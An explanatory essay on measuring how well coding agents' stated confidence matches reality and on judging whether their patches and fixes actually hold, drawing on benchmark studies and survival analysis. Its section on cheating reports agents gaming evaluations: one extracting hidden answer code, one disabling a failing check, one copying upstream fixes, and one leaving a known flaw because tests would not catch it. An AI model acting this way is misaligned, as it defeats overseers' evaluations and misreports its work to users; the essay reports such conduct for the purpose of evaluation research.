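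This hypothesis is reasonable, but the experiment is weak evidence for it. Each tool was tested on a different kind of question, so the questions could explain the difference. The measure also excludes correct answers. With search and training, the model's accuracy on the factual questions rose from 15.5% to 43.1%, so its overall overconfidence may have shrunk even though it became more confident in its wrong answers. Running code also helps only if the agent runs something that could expose the fault, and Barkan and colleagues' Sonnet agents grew more overconfident even though they could run code throughout.

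### After the work

Most people ask for an estimate at the end, when they have to decide whether to accept a patch. In Kaddour and colleagues' experiment, the reviewers tended to be overconfident. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed tasks were 70% or higher, while 11% of the estimates for successful tasks were below 30%. Low estimates were therefore rare, and high ones were weak evidence of success.

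Barkan and colleagues got more mixed results when they asked the acting agent to judge its own submission. For four of the ten models, the final estimates ranked the tasks significantly better than the first-step estimates did. Several Sonnet models became worse at ranking tasks as they worked, but recovered some of that ability when the prompt told them that the work was over and the tests were about to run. So we can't conclude that seeing the finished work generally makes estimates worse.

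Claude Opus 5, a newer model, is the clearest exception to the general overconfidence. *Your Agents Are Not Time Aware*, a post from August 2026, describes a test in which agents had to recreate a program from its compiled version and its documentation. After each run, the researchers asked the agent in a separate message to rate how well it had done from 0 to 100, then compared the rating with the percentage of hidden tests that its program passed. Claude Opus 5 underrated itself by 11 to 15 points, while GPT-5.6 Sol overrated itself by 7. In an earlier round, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had both overrated themselves by about 20 points.

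The model, the timing and the wording of the question all changed between the rounds, so modesty is only one possible explanation for Opus 5's answers. The earlier models got the question in their original instructions, which told them to answer from their "own sense of effort". A separate message asking "How well did you do?" may also suggest that something is wrong.

Opus 5 passed 96.8% of the tests on average, so on a scale that ends at 100 it could hardly have overrated itself by more than about 3 points on average. An agent with the same results that answered 84 every time would have underrated itself by 13 points, even if it knew nothing about its work. When Opus 5 and Sol attempted to recreate the PHP interpreter, one passed 7% of the tests and the other 14.5%, and both guessed around 70. We would expect this pattern from agents whose self-ratings vary less than their results, because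 they would be underconfident on easy tasks and overconfident on hard ones. The ratings are also grades rather than probabilities, so they don't show whether Opus 5 would understate its chance of producing a program that passes every test.

### The same model or another

Kaddour and colleagues used separate instances of the model that wrote the patch as reviewers, so the reviewers weren't defending their own earlier decisions. But the agent that wrote the patch may know things the patch doesn't show, such as that it gave up on a failing test. A low score for the reviewer could reflect poor code review as much as poor self-knowledge.

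They also swapped the reviewers on 25 tasks. GPT gave its own patches an average 74% chance of success and Gemini's 51%, while Gemini gave its own 72% and GPT's 91%. GPT's preference for its own patches is probably partly justified, since 35% of GPT's patches worked in the full sample and only 22% of Gemini's did. Self-preference can't explain the overconfidence, because Gemini gave GPT's patches even higher estimates than its own.

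Adding more models of the same kind doesn't help much if they all err in the same direction. Before starting work, the three models gave estimates on the same side of 50% for 87% of tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

A stronger reviewer can help, however. Suvarna and colleagues gave three models the logs of 32 attempts by Qwen3.5-9B at each task, had them score every attempt, and took the attempt each model scored highest. On TBLite, an attempt chosen at random passed 42.0% of the time, and a perfect judge's choices would have passed 85.0% of the time. Qwen3.5-9B's choices passed 54.2% of the time and GLM-5.2's passed 64.6%. On one task where only one attempt had passed, Qwen3.5-9B scored 31 of the 32 as successes, while GLM-5.2 picked the one that passed.

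GLM-5.2 was also the best judge of its own attempts. On TBLite it closed 74% of the gap between random and perfect choice, while the small models closed about 31% when judging the same attempts. In this test, the judge's strength mattered more than whether it was judging its own work. Choosing among attempts at one task is easier in one respect than giving a probability, because a judge that scores every attempt 30 points too high can still choose well.

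### A neutral question or an instruction to find faults

A reviewer who is asked whether a patch is correct may look mainly for signs that it is. Kaddour and colleagues therefore told some reviewers to search for bugs, edge cases and gaps before giving an estimate. One patch that failed was supposed to make a book identifier appear in search results on the website OpenLibrary. The neutral reviewer saw a sensible one-line addition and gave the patch an 85% chance of being correct. The fault-finding reviewer traced the data further, noticed that a later function would still leave the identifier out, and gave the patch a 25% chance.

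Across all tasks, this instruction gave the lowest ECE for every model. It also reduced the share of failed patches given an estimate of at least 70%, from 72% to 45%. It could have done this by lowering every estimate by the same amount, which a reviewer could do by subtraction, or by lowering the estimates for bad patches more, which would help the reviewer tell bad patches from good ones.

| Average fall in the estimate | Patches that worked | Patches that failed |
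|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 11 points | 12 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 points | 18 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 points | 16 points |

For GPT, the instruction to find faults only lowered the reviewer's estimates. Platt scaling of its neutral estimates gave a lower ECE and costs almost nothing, whereas the fault-finding reviews cost $0.52 per patch, compared with $0.23 for the neutral ones. For Gemini and Claude, the instruction seems to have helped the reviewer find real faults, but with only 22 and 27 successes, chance could explain the differences.

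A team can also combine the estimates an agent gives before and after the work. Using the lower of the two reduced GPT's ECE to 0.32, from 0.42 with the later estimate alone. Using the higher one gave GPT and Claude their best AUROCs, 0.68 and 0.65, but made the overconfidence worse. A team that plans to recalibrate might prefer the higher estimate, though this result comes from the same 100 tasks and should be tested on new ones.

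### A number or a decision

We can let the agent accept or decline a task instead of asking it for a probability. Suppose success earns a reward *r* and failure costs *c*. If the probability of success is *p*, accepting has an expected profit of *pr* − (1 − *p*)*c*, which is positive when *p* is greater than *c*/(*r* + *c*). If success pays $1 and failure costs $1, an agent that only cares about expected profit should accept when it thinks its chance is above 50%. If failure costs $9, it should accept when it thinks its chance is above 90%. Its choices at several penalties would therefore give upper and lower bounds on its estimate.

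Barkan and colleagues offered models nine coding contracts in a row, each paying $1 for success and costing $1 for failure. They chose the tasks so that a model could solve about half of them. A model that accepted every contract would break even on average, and one with perfect judgement would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered. The models stated their probability of success with each decision, and learned the result whenever they accepted.

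Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half the contracts by the fifth offer, and its profits rose. Its stated probabilities fell much less and stayed too high, and it got no better at telling which tasks it could solve. GPT-4.1 kept accepting almost everything and made roughly zero profit. For all the models, a simple threshold on the stated probability predicted most decisions, so the models mostly acted in line with their stated probabilities. But they were also risk-averse, so a refusal doesn't show that a model puts its chance of success below 50%.

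In an earlier post, *Do LLMs know what they're capable of?* (2025), the same three researchers had a program, instead of the model, decide which contracts to accept. When the program accepted only contracts that GPT-4.1 gave more than a 50% chance of success, it accepted every contract and broke even. With a threshold of 97%, it would have earned about 10 cents per contract. The researchers chose that threshold after seeing the outcomes, so a team that set it in advance would probably earn a little less.

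Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, found much less agreement between models' stated probabilities and their actions. They tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are now old. In one experiment, they asked each model for the probability of a future event and then, separately, had it bet on that event at given market odds. Each model bet on the side its own probability favoured in at most 79% of cases, and the GPT models usually bet on the other side. Nearly all the models could bet sensibly on a fair coin, so they understood the task. A sensible bettor might move towards the market's odds after seeing them, which would explain smaller bets but not bets on the opposite side.

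In another experiment, the models had a search tool that reliably returned the right answer, and the prompt told them to use it only if they were unsure. They used it somewhat more when their confidence was low, but the link was generally only moderate. In some cases it was close to zero, such as for Mistral's stated confidence and the confidence calculated from Llama's output probabilities. Better calibration barely predicted more consistent behaviour. Pal and colleagues suggest that the usual ways of asking for confidence may miss whatever drives the model's behaviour, or that the model may have no stable confidence to measure.

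The conflict with Barkan and colleagues may be due to how the two studies asked for the probability. Barkan and colleagues had models give the probability and the decision in the same reply, so a model could make one fit the other. Pal and colleagues asked for them in separate conversations. Pal and colleagues also found that telling a model to include its confidence in its answer made it more consistent about when to back down if a user challenged it, by one of their two measures. If this explanation is right, a probability that the agent writes next to its decision will be a better guide to that decision than one collected earlier.

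A model's reported confidence may be a poor guide to whether its answer is right. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had eight models answer exam-style questions and rate their confidence. Later, each model saw its answer again and chose whether to give it to a user or reply "I don't know". The confidence rating predicted this choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right, by an average of 0.16 AUROC.

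This may happen because a model withholds every answer it rates below some level. Its ratings would then predict the choice very well, even if they were only rough estimates of correctness. To rule this out, Kumaran used the probabilities that four of the models assigned to the answer options as they chose one. These probabilities separated right from wrong answers better than the ratings did. Kumaran then removed the part of each rating that the probabilities could account for. The remainder still predicted whether the model would keep its answer rather than withhold it (median AUROC 0.64), but no longer predicted whether the answer was right (0.49).

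So a model's stated confidence seems to reflect both its evidence about the answer and its readiness to commit to it. The test is less conclusive for models that reason at length, because the probability of the final answer leaves out most of their uncertainty. It also used questions with short answers, so the result may not carry over to agents. If it does, we should expect an agent that has just submitted its work to state high confidence, because it was ready to commit when it submitted. But readiness to commit can't fully explain overconfidence, because Kaddour and colleagues' reviewers were overconfident too, and they hadn't submitted anything.

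### Which question suits which decision

A team deciding whether to have an agent attempt a task should ask for its chance of success beforehand and correct the answer using past results. If an attempt costs $2 and a working patch is worth $5, an attempt is worthwhile when its chance of success is above 40%. Claude Opus 4.5's advance estimates averaged 64%. A team that trusted them and had the agent attempt every task would lose about 65 cents per task, because only 27% of the patches would work. If the corrected estimates never rise above 40%, the team shouldn't use the agent for these tasks.

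A team deciding whether to stop a run has little reason to rely on the agent's confidence. A spending limit or a test that the agent has to pass by a certain point would be safer, unless the team has found in its own records that falling confidence predicts failure for the model it uses.

A team choosing which finished patches a person should inspect first should use the strongest reviewer available and tell it to look for faults. At the prices Kaddour and colleagues paid, checking 100 patches this way would cost about $29 more than asking a neutral question. That is cheap compared with a developer's time, but the team should check that the instruction improves the ranking and doesn't just lower the estimates. None of these methods is good enough to accept patches without tests or review. Even the reviewers told to look for faults gave 45% of the failed patches at least a 70% chance of success.

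For forecasting how many of next month's patches will work, the past success rate on similar tasks is a better starting point than any of the raw estimates. To get an agent to ask for help when it is unsure, developers can have it state its probability of success and use a program to enforce a threshold, since an agent that states 40% may carry on regardless.

Whatever the decision, the log should also include the exact question and the stage of the work at which the agent received it. The OpenLibrary estimate moved by 60 points when only the instruction changed, so a team that rewords its prompt can't treat the estimates from before and after the change as one series.

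## Deciding whether the claim came true

The last field in the log is the outcome label, which records whether a claim was judged true or false. The label can be wrong. If a faulty test fails a good patch, an agent that gave the patch a 90% chance of working will look overconfident.

### What each source of a verdict misses

| Source | What it can observe | False claims it lets through | True claims it rejects |
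|---|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Behaviour on chosen inputs | Faults on other inputs | Correct fixes that differ from what the test's author expected |
| Maintainers' review | The code, as an experienced person reads it | Faults that appear only when the code runs | Working fixes with poor style or missing documentation |
| Users' complaints | Problems that somebody noticed and reported | Faults that nobody noticed or reported | Working fixes that a user misunderstood |
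| Language-model judge | The text, and whatever it can run or look up | Confident claims with plausible evidence | True claims that nobody explicitly checked |

A coding benchmark usually has reproduction tests, which fail on the faulty code and pass after a known good fix, and regression tests, which check that everything else still works. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, call a patch "plausible" if it passes a given set of tests. It is correct only if it also meets the requirement on untested inputs. Comparing the patch with the developers' fix isn't a good substitute for tests. In one study they cover, 45 of the 177 patches that researchers judged correct differed in their code from the developers' fixes.

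How often wrong patches pass depends on the tests and the task. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) examined 216 patches to short programs that passed the tests but differed from the reference fix, and found four wrong (1.85%). It attributes this low rate to the programs being nearly correct to begin with, which left little for a weak test to miss. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) found 484 wrong patches among those that had passed the tests in SWE-Gym, a collection of tasks for training coding agents. Extra tests caught 264 of them. Each new test had to reject a wrong patch but accept the reference fix and every other passing patch not known to be wrong. The researchers couldn't add tests for 81 tasks, usually because no patch of that last kind existed to show that a new test was fair.

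Maintainers can miss things that only a measurement would show. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) studied changes that coding agents wrote to speed up software. Only one in nine included a performance test, and in most of the merged fixes the added tests also passed on the old, slow code. A merge is therefore good evidence for the claim "the maintainers accepted my change" but weak evidence for "the page now loads twice as fast".

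### What label errors do to a score

Suppose an agent gives each of 1,000 fixes an 80% chance of being correct, and 800 are correct. The tests reject 20% of correct fixes and accept 5% of wrong ones. They pass 640 correct fixes and 10 wrong ones, so the measured success rate is 65%. The agent looks overconfident by 15 points even though it was perfectly calibrated.

In general, if *t* is the true success rate, *r* is the share of correct fixes that the tests reject, and *a* is the share of wrong fixes that they accept, then

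recorded rate = *t*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *t*)*a*.

The size of the distortion depends on the true rate. The same tests would record a true rate of 20% correctly, because the two kinds of error cancel, but would record a true rate of 10% as 12.5%. They can therefore make a calibrated agent look overconfident on easy tasks and underconfident on very hard ones.

Label errors also change which stated probability gets the best score. Against these labels, the agent's honest 80% has an expected Brier score of 0.25, while 65% would score 0.23. The Brier score is still proper, but predicting the test result now gets a better score than predicting whether the fix is correct. Label errors lower measured discrimination too. An agent that gave 100% to every correct fix and 0% to every wrong one would have an AUROC of 1 with accurate labels, but only 0.76 with these. Some of the low AUROCs that Kaddour and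 colleagues found could therefore be due to faulty tests.

If we know the error rates, we can reverse the calculation:

*t* = (recorded rate − *a*) / (1 − *r* − *a*).

Here the formula gives 0.60/0.75, or 80%. If we wrongly believed that the tests rejected only 10% of correct fixes, we would get 71%. The error rates have to come from a sample of fixes whose correctness someone has established another way. The formula corrects only the average and doesn't show which labels are wrong.

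### Broken tasks in SWE-bench Pro

Kaddour and colleagues drew their 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro. In July 2026 OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. Investigating agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, found 200 of these broken (27.4% of the 731), and software engineers found 249 broken (34.1%). The other 445 tasks got no detailed review, so the true share could be higher. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit of the whole set, put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15% to 24%.

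In some of the broken tasks, the tests reject correct patches because they check for details missing from the instructions. If every broken task had rejected a correct patch for this reason, each of Kaddour and colleagues' success rates would be 30 points higher.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| If every broken task hid a success | 65% | 52% | 57% |
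| If the models did equally well on broken and sound tasks | 50% | 31% | 39% |
| Average estimate for finished patches | 73% | 77% | 61% |

Even in this extreme case, all three models would be overconfident. The bound assumes that 30% of the sampled tasks were broken and the labels on the rest were right. The share of broken tasks in a random sample of 100 could easily differ from the benchmark's by four or five points. If we use the engineers' figure of 34.1%, Claude's upper bound becomes 61.1%, which matches its average estimate. GPT's overconfidence would disappear if 38% of the tasks were broken and all the broken tasks hid successes. For Gemini, the share would have to be 55%.

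The third row of the table is based on more realistic assumptions. The tests still fail every patch on the broken tasks, but the models really solve those tasks as often as the sound ones. GPT would then have succeeded on 35 of 70 sound tasks, or 50%, and would be overconfident by 23 points instead of 38.

Even this probably corrects too much, because many broken tasks can be passed. OpenAI reports a best pass rate of 80.3% on the public tasks. If only 70% of the tasks are sound, at least 10 points of that must have come from broken ones. Some broken tasks have tests so weak that an incomplete fix can pass. The engineers chose this as the most common problem for 9.4% of the benchmark. Models may also guess the unstated details or know them from training. Broken tests have probably exaggerated the models' overconfidence, but they are very unlikely to account for all of it.

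An older benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, has similar problems. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported that at least 59.4% of the problems it audited had tests that reject correct fixes. But OpenAI audited only the 27.6% of the benchmark that models often failed, so the finding shows that at least 16% of all problems in the benchmark have such tests.

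### Passing the tests and being ready to merge

A patch can pass good tests and still be unsuitable for the project. In 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had an agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The agent's patches passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the patches and judged none could be merged without further work.

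However, only four of those 15 had passed the tests, so there is much less evidence about passing patches than "none of 15" implies. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and one had a fault in its core function. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to make each passing patch mergeable, compared with the average of 1.3 hours the original maintainers had needed per task.

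In a larger study, METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (March 2026), four maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 patches by five models without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of these. METR took this as a measure of how strict or inconsistent the reviewers were, and divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so it would report a 34% acceptance rate as 50%.

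Dividing by 0.68 is the same as using the earlier formula for *t* with *r* at 32% and *a* at zero. If the maintainers also accepted some patches that shouldn't be merged, the true rates would be lower than METR's. The 68% is also uncertain. With 47 patches, its 95% interval runs from about 54% to 80%, and METR's intervals don't account for this uncertainty.

After the correction, about half of the passing patches still weren't mergeable, and the maintainers' acceptance rate was on average 24 points below the test pass rate, compared with 35 points before the correction. Maintainers rejected some patches for faults in what the code did and others only for its style. Unlike human contributors, the agents also couldn't respond to comments. These results are a good reason to doubt an agent that says "this is ready to merge" because the tests pass. They're much weaker evidence against "the bug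 is fixed", since a fix can work and still be badly written.

METR also had maintainers review 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found a valid patch for only one issue. This result can be consistent with OpenAI's 59.4% because OpenAI counted tests that would reject some correct fix, even if they hadn't yet rejected one, while METR counted correct fixes that the tests had actually rejected. With only 27 issues, METR's rate could also plausibly be as high as 19%.

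### A defect fixed and a task unsolved

Even an accurate label gives the wrong score if it is for a different question from the one the agent answered. In *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) show how much two reasonable labels can differ. They studied 400 attempts at SWE-bench Pro tasks by four models with visible reasoning. For the 188 failed attempts, they traced defects in the patch to false claims in the agent's reasoning, such as claims about how the existing code behaves.

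They found 182 such claims. For each one, they replayed the attempt to just before the agent submitted its patch, sent a message correcting the claim, and let the agent revise its work.

| Outcome after correcting one claim | Replays | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The agent fixed the linked defect | 162 of 182 | 89.0% |
| The patch passed more tests than before | 34 of 182 | 18.7% |
| The patch resolved the whole task | 21 of 182 | 11.5% |

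Suppose the agent had given a 90% chance of success after each revision. If success meant fixing the defect, the agent would have been almost perfectly calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.10. If success meant solving the task, it would have been overconfident by 78 percentage points, with a score of 0.72.

In many replays the patch had other defects, and in some the tests didn't cover the defect the agent had fixed. One task was to stop ordinary users of a forum from creating certain reserved tags. The agent treated tags as case-sensitive, but the forum converts every tag to lower case, so a user could still create the reserved tag "locked" by typing "LOCKED". Fixing this would close a security hole without changing any test result.

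The figure of 162 is less certain than the test results, because the researcher who identified each false claim also decided whether the agent had fixed the linked defect. Someone who didn't know what the correction was supposed to achieve might have been stricter.

### When the agent cheats

METR (2026) ran into a harder problem of definition in June, when it tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR counts exploiting a bug in the test environment, or using a method the task forbids, as cheating. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

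| How METR counted the cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual practice | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

METR doesn't regard any of these figures as robust. Excluding the cheating attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. It could also bias the result upwards if a model cheats more often on tasks it can't solve honestly.

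When an agent cheats on a task, how to score its self-report depends on what it claimed. If it copied the expected answer, "I solved this within the rules" is false, but "The output matches the expected answer" is true. If it was asked beforehand whether it could solve the task honestly, the cheating attempt doesn't show whether it could, because it might have succeeded without cheating.

CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found milder examples in its own tests in 2025. One model, o4-mini, passed five of 498 tasks in SWE-bench Verified with patches that clearly wouldn't have worked in practice. In one, a bug made a built-in check fail, and the model disabled the check. Another model, o3, looked up a newer version of the software on two tasks and read how its developers had fixed the bug. A patch copied like this may work, so the claim "the bug is fixed" could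 be true, but the patch is poor evidence that the model can fix a bug nobody has fixed before.

CAISI's search tool may have missed some cases, and some shortcuts are hard to see in the finished patch. In one of Wang and colleagues' runs, the agent passed after knowingly leaving a flaw in its code because "tests won't check". This was visible in the agent's reasoning, but many commercial models don't show theirs.

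### Claims that nobody checks

Outside benchmarks, most claims are never labeled true or false, and the ones that are aren't typical. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 assurances, of which 800 are true. Users check 60% of the false ones, because something looks wrong, but only 10% of the true ones. They therefore check 120 false claims and 80 true ones. The actual rate of true claims is 80%, but a scorer would get 40% by counting only the checked claims, or 88% by assuming that every claim without a complaint is true.

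Maintainers' checks are also uneven. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites a finding that 61.4% of agents' pull requests have no record of a human review. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), among agents' pull requests that received any review, 57.6% were reviewed only by other agents and 8.1% only by people. Maintainers may read a change without commenting, so these figures don't show how many changes nobody looked at. But a scorer who relies on recorded reviews has no human verdict for a large share of the work.

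The simplest remedy is a random audit. If a team picks 100 of the 1,000 assurances at random and checks each one thoroughly, it should find about 80 true, with a margin of error of about seven percentage points. The team has to settle every claim it picks, including those that are tedious to check.

A team can also combine complaints and audits. In the example, users have already settled 200 claims, 80 of them true. The team then audits 100 of the other 800 at random and finds 90 true, which suggests that about 720 of the 800 are true. The estimate is again 800 true claims in 1,000, but the margin of error falls to about four points because the audit no longer has to cover the claims users have checked. This works only if the users' verdicts are right.

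Teams often want to check risky claims more often than routine ones. They can do this without distorting the result if they set each claim's chance of being audited in advance and weight each checked claim by one divided by that chance. Suppose a team audits half of 100 claims about deployments and 5% of 900 claims about small edits, and finds that 30 of the 50 deployment claims and 43 of the 45 small-edit claims are true. Pooling these without weights gives 73 out of 95, or 77%. With weights, each deployment claim counts twice and each small-edit claim counts 20 times, which gives 60 + 860 = 920 true claims out of 1,000, or 92%. The drawback is that one more false claim among the 45 audited small-edit claims would lower the estimate by two points.

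The same weighting would correct the users' record, because 80 divided by 0.1 is 800 and 120 divided by 0.6 is 200. But a real team wouldn't know the chances of 0.1 and 0.6, because they depend on whether the claim is true, which is what the team is trying to find out. So the team needs to control at least some of the checking.

### How accurate language-model judges are

A language model can check thousands of claims cheaply, but it adds errors of its own. Wang and colleagues used GPT-5.6-Luna to check 76,537 claims from agents' reasoning. The model could read the original code, run tests and look up documentation. The researchers reviewed a sample of 896 claims that it had labeled false and agreed with the label for 773 (86.3%). The model also caught 150 of the 182 false claims that the researchers had traced to defects (82.4%). It left 7.1% of all claims undecided.

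The FaithDetector checker, which Yang and colleagues tested on agents' work reports, missed 13% of unfaithful claims and wrongly flagged 2.2% of faithful ones. With the same error rates on 1,000 claims, 800 of them true, it would label 808 true. That total is close to correct, but it would include 26 false claims and leave out 18 true ones. The labels would therefore be accurate enough to judge calibration overall, but not to decide whether to trust a particular report. Other judges can be far worse. The best one Advani tried on customer-service conversations caught only 13% of false successes.

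Sometimes researchers report only a measure of overall agreement. Tang and colleagues compared their automatic checker with 400 human labels of chatbots' replies and found an agreement of 0.70, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They say the checker tends to flag too many replies rather than miss failures. That shows the direction of the bias, but a scorer needs *r* and *a* separately to correct a success rate. Tang and colleagues also separated one model's results from the rest because that model was judging its own replies.

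Agreement between judges doesn't prove that their verdict is right. In the SWE-Gym study, two families of models both called 172 patches incorrect, but neither had produced an input on which any of these patches failed when run, so the researchers recorded them as undetermined. This rule is sensible when a judge can run the code, because anyone can check a failing example.

None of these judges had to settle a forecast about events outside the software, such as whether a shop will receive 50,000 orders next month. A judge of such forecasts must find the right records and apply the agreed wording and deadline, so its error rate could be quite different.

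A team can measure its own judge by having people label a random sample of claims without seeing the judge's verdicts. If 160 of 200 sampled claims are true, the team has only 40 false claims from which to estimate how often the judge catches one. If it catches 35 of them, the 95% interval for its catch rate runs from about 74% to 95%. Labeling more of the claims the judge has flagged would narrow the interval, as long as the team weights each claim to account for its chance of selection.

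## Testing whether a fix holds over time

Checking a fix on the day of delivery, however accurately, can't establish that "this error will not come back". Somebody has to decide beforehand what would count as a failure, then watch the fix for the agreed period.

### Three ways for a fix to fail

A fix can stop holding because the original failure returns, the fix breaks something else, or the team reverts it (removes the change from the code). Logging these as separate claims is better because a fix for overselling could stop every double sale but slow the checkout so much that the team reverts it within a week.

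| Event | What to record | When it doesn't count against the fix |
|---|---|---|
| The original failure returns | The failing case, the date, the version, and how much use the software has had since the fix | A different fault produces the same error message |
| The fix breaks something else | A case that worked just before the fix and fails just after it | A newer change caused the failure |
| The team reverts the fix | The commit that removes it, the stated reason, and any replacement | The team dropped or redesigned the feature |

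*Why Not Fix It Once and for All?* (2026), a study of security vulnerabilities that needed several patches, distinguishes incomplete fixes from fixes that introduce new bugs. It recommends testing that the known attack no longer works, normal functions still work, and the fix hasn't created new faults. An agent that reruns only the original failing case has done only the first of these tests. The study also warns against treating all such vulnerabilities alike, because a defective first patch is only one reason a second may be needed.

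Reverts are the easiest event to find but the hardest to interpret. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) notes that they can come from refactoring or redesign as well as from defects. If a team removes a sound fix as part of a page redesign, the old error may return, but this is not evidence that the fix was weak. In that case, the scorer should treat follow-up on the fix as having ended on the day of the revert.

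### Tracing a later failure to its cause

Suppose an error appears six weeks after a fix, and the project has merged 300 other changes in that time. The scorer can run the failing case on the versions of the code from just before the fix, just after it, and today.

| Just before the fix | Just after the fix | Today | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | Fails | Fails | The fix never covered this case |
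| Fails | Works | Fails | A later change undid the fix |
| Works | Fails | Fails | The fix broke something |
| Works | Works | Fails | A later change broke something |

All three runs should use the same libraries and data. If the version just after the fix passed this case in March and fails it now, something outside the code has probably changed. If the table suggests that a later change caused the failure, the scorer can find that change by testing the version halfway through the 300 changes, then the version halfway through the half that contains the fault, and so on. This takes about nine tests.

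Some failures occur only when two changes interact. Suppose the overselling fix locks an item's stock record during checkout, and a later change to refunds takes the same lock and never releases it. The checkout freezes, although the fix worked before the refund change. The wording of the agent's claim determines whether it was false. "Version 3.8 no longer oversells" is still true, but "customers will have no trouble at the checkout for 30 days" is false, whoever caused the trouble.

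Researchers who study thousands of projects can't rerun every failure, so they rely on less direct evidence. *Who Finishes the Job?* followed 4,505 merged pull requests by coding agents for 30 days each. For 22.9% of them, a later change labeled as a fix edited at least one of the same files. A language model, checked against human annotators, then compared the descriptions and edits of each pair. It found that the later change repaired the earlier one for 4.5% of all the pull requests. A scorer who blamed the earlier change whenever a fix touched the same file would therefore have overstated the failure rate about fivefold.

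The shared-file rule can also miss failures, because a fault in one file may need a repair in another. In a collection of 6,946 Linux kernel bugs, *SoK* (2026) found that 10.3% of the fixes were outside the directory where the crash occurred. Linux developers have a better source for attribution, a "Fixes:" line in which they name the earlier commit that a patch repairs. *SoK* found that at least 4.1% of the fixes in the collection repaired another fix in it. Sometimes the repairs form a chain in which a commit that fixes one regression introduces the next, as *An Empirical Study of Regression Bug Chains in Linux* (Xiao, Zheng and colleagues) describes.

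### Faults that come and go

An intermittent fault can be absent for a while even if the fix did nothing. Suppose a server crashes at random, once a month on average. If the fix did nothing, the chance of *t* months without a crash is e^(−*t*), which is 37% for one month, 14% for two and 5% for three. An agent whose fixes never work would therefore be right 37% of the time when it claimed that such a crash wouldn't return within a month, so a scorer should compare the agent's record with 37% rather than zero.

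The chance that the fix did nothing also depends on how often such fixes work, so it isn't the same as the 5%. If half of them work, the chance is 27% after one quiet month and about 5% after three. If only one in five works, it is still 17% after three.

These figures assume that a fix works completely or not at all. If a fix only halved the crash rate, there would still be a 22% chance of three months without a crash, so this is only weak evidence that the fault is completely gone. The figures also assume that traffic stays the same. If it halves, three months without a crash provide only as much evidence as a month and a half would at the old level. The log should therefore record the number of requests or runs as well as days.

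The earlier crash rate may be wrong too, because teams tend to repair a fault after a bad spell. Suppose a crash occurs once every three months on average, but occurred three times in March. If a repair at the end of March did nothing, there would still be a 37% chance of no crash before July.

Triggering the fault on purpose is much faster, if somebody knows how. The shop's 1,000-run stress test might take an evening. For a fault as rare as the shop's, the comparison of three versions above would also need hundreds of runs on each version. But many timing faults have no known trigger. In *SoK*'s collection, 44.7% of concurrency bugs, a class that includes race conditions, had no program that reproduced them, compared with 22.4% of other bugs. Without a trigger, the team may have to wait.

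### Fixes that nobody can follow to the end

Waiting creates another problem, because developers keep changing the code. A case is censored if its follow-up ended before anyone could settle the claim.

Suppose a team wants to know what share of 100 fixes hold for 90 days. Ten fail by day 30. The team then rewrites the code that contains 40 of the others, so nobody can tell whether those 40 would have held for 90 days. Of the remaining 50, ten fail by day 90.

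| Treatment of the 40 overwritten fixes | Calculation | Share that hold |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as successes | 80 / 100 | 80% |
| Drop them | 40 / 60 | 67% |
| Kaplan–Meier estimate | 90/100 × 40/50 | 72% |

Counting the 40 as successes treats them as having survived 60 days when they were no longer in place. Dropping them makes the estimate too low, because it removes 40 fixes that survived the first month but keeps all ten that didn't. The Kaplan–Meier estimate uses each fix for as long as someone could observe it. Of the 100 fixes in place at the start, 90% survived the first period, and of the 50 still in place after the rewrite, 80% survived the second. Multiplying these gives an estimated survival rate of 72% over both periods. With exact dates, the calculation has one such step for every day on which a fix fails.

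The choice of method has a large effect on the agent's score. If the agent had given every fix an 80% chance of holding for 90 days, it would look perfectly calibrated under the first method, 13 points overconfident under the second, and 8 points overconfident under the third.

Kaplan–Meier assumes that the overwritten fixes would have failed at the same rate as the ones that stayed. That assumption is wrong if developers distrust weak fixes and rewrite them sooner. If half of the 40 would have failed by day 90, the true share is 60%, so 72% is too high. If the team mostly rewrote sound code and only two of the 40 would have failed, the true share is 78%. Without any assumption about the 40, the share could be anywhere from 40% to 80%, and a scorer should publish that range beside the estimate.

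It helps to record why the team rewrote each piece of code. If a developer replaced a fix because it was failing, it should count as a failure, not as censored. The scorer can also make a separate estimate for each codebase, so that a project with both weak fixes and frequent rewrites doesn't distort the estimates for other projects.

The 80% figure is still useful to a manager who wants to know how many of the 100 fixes will cause trouble within 90 days, given how often the team rewrites its code. That manager should expect 20. The 72% figure applies if the team plans to leave the code alone.

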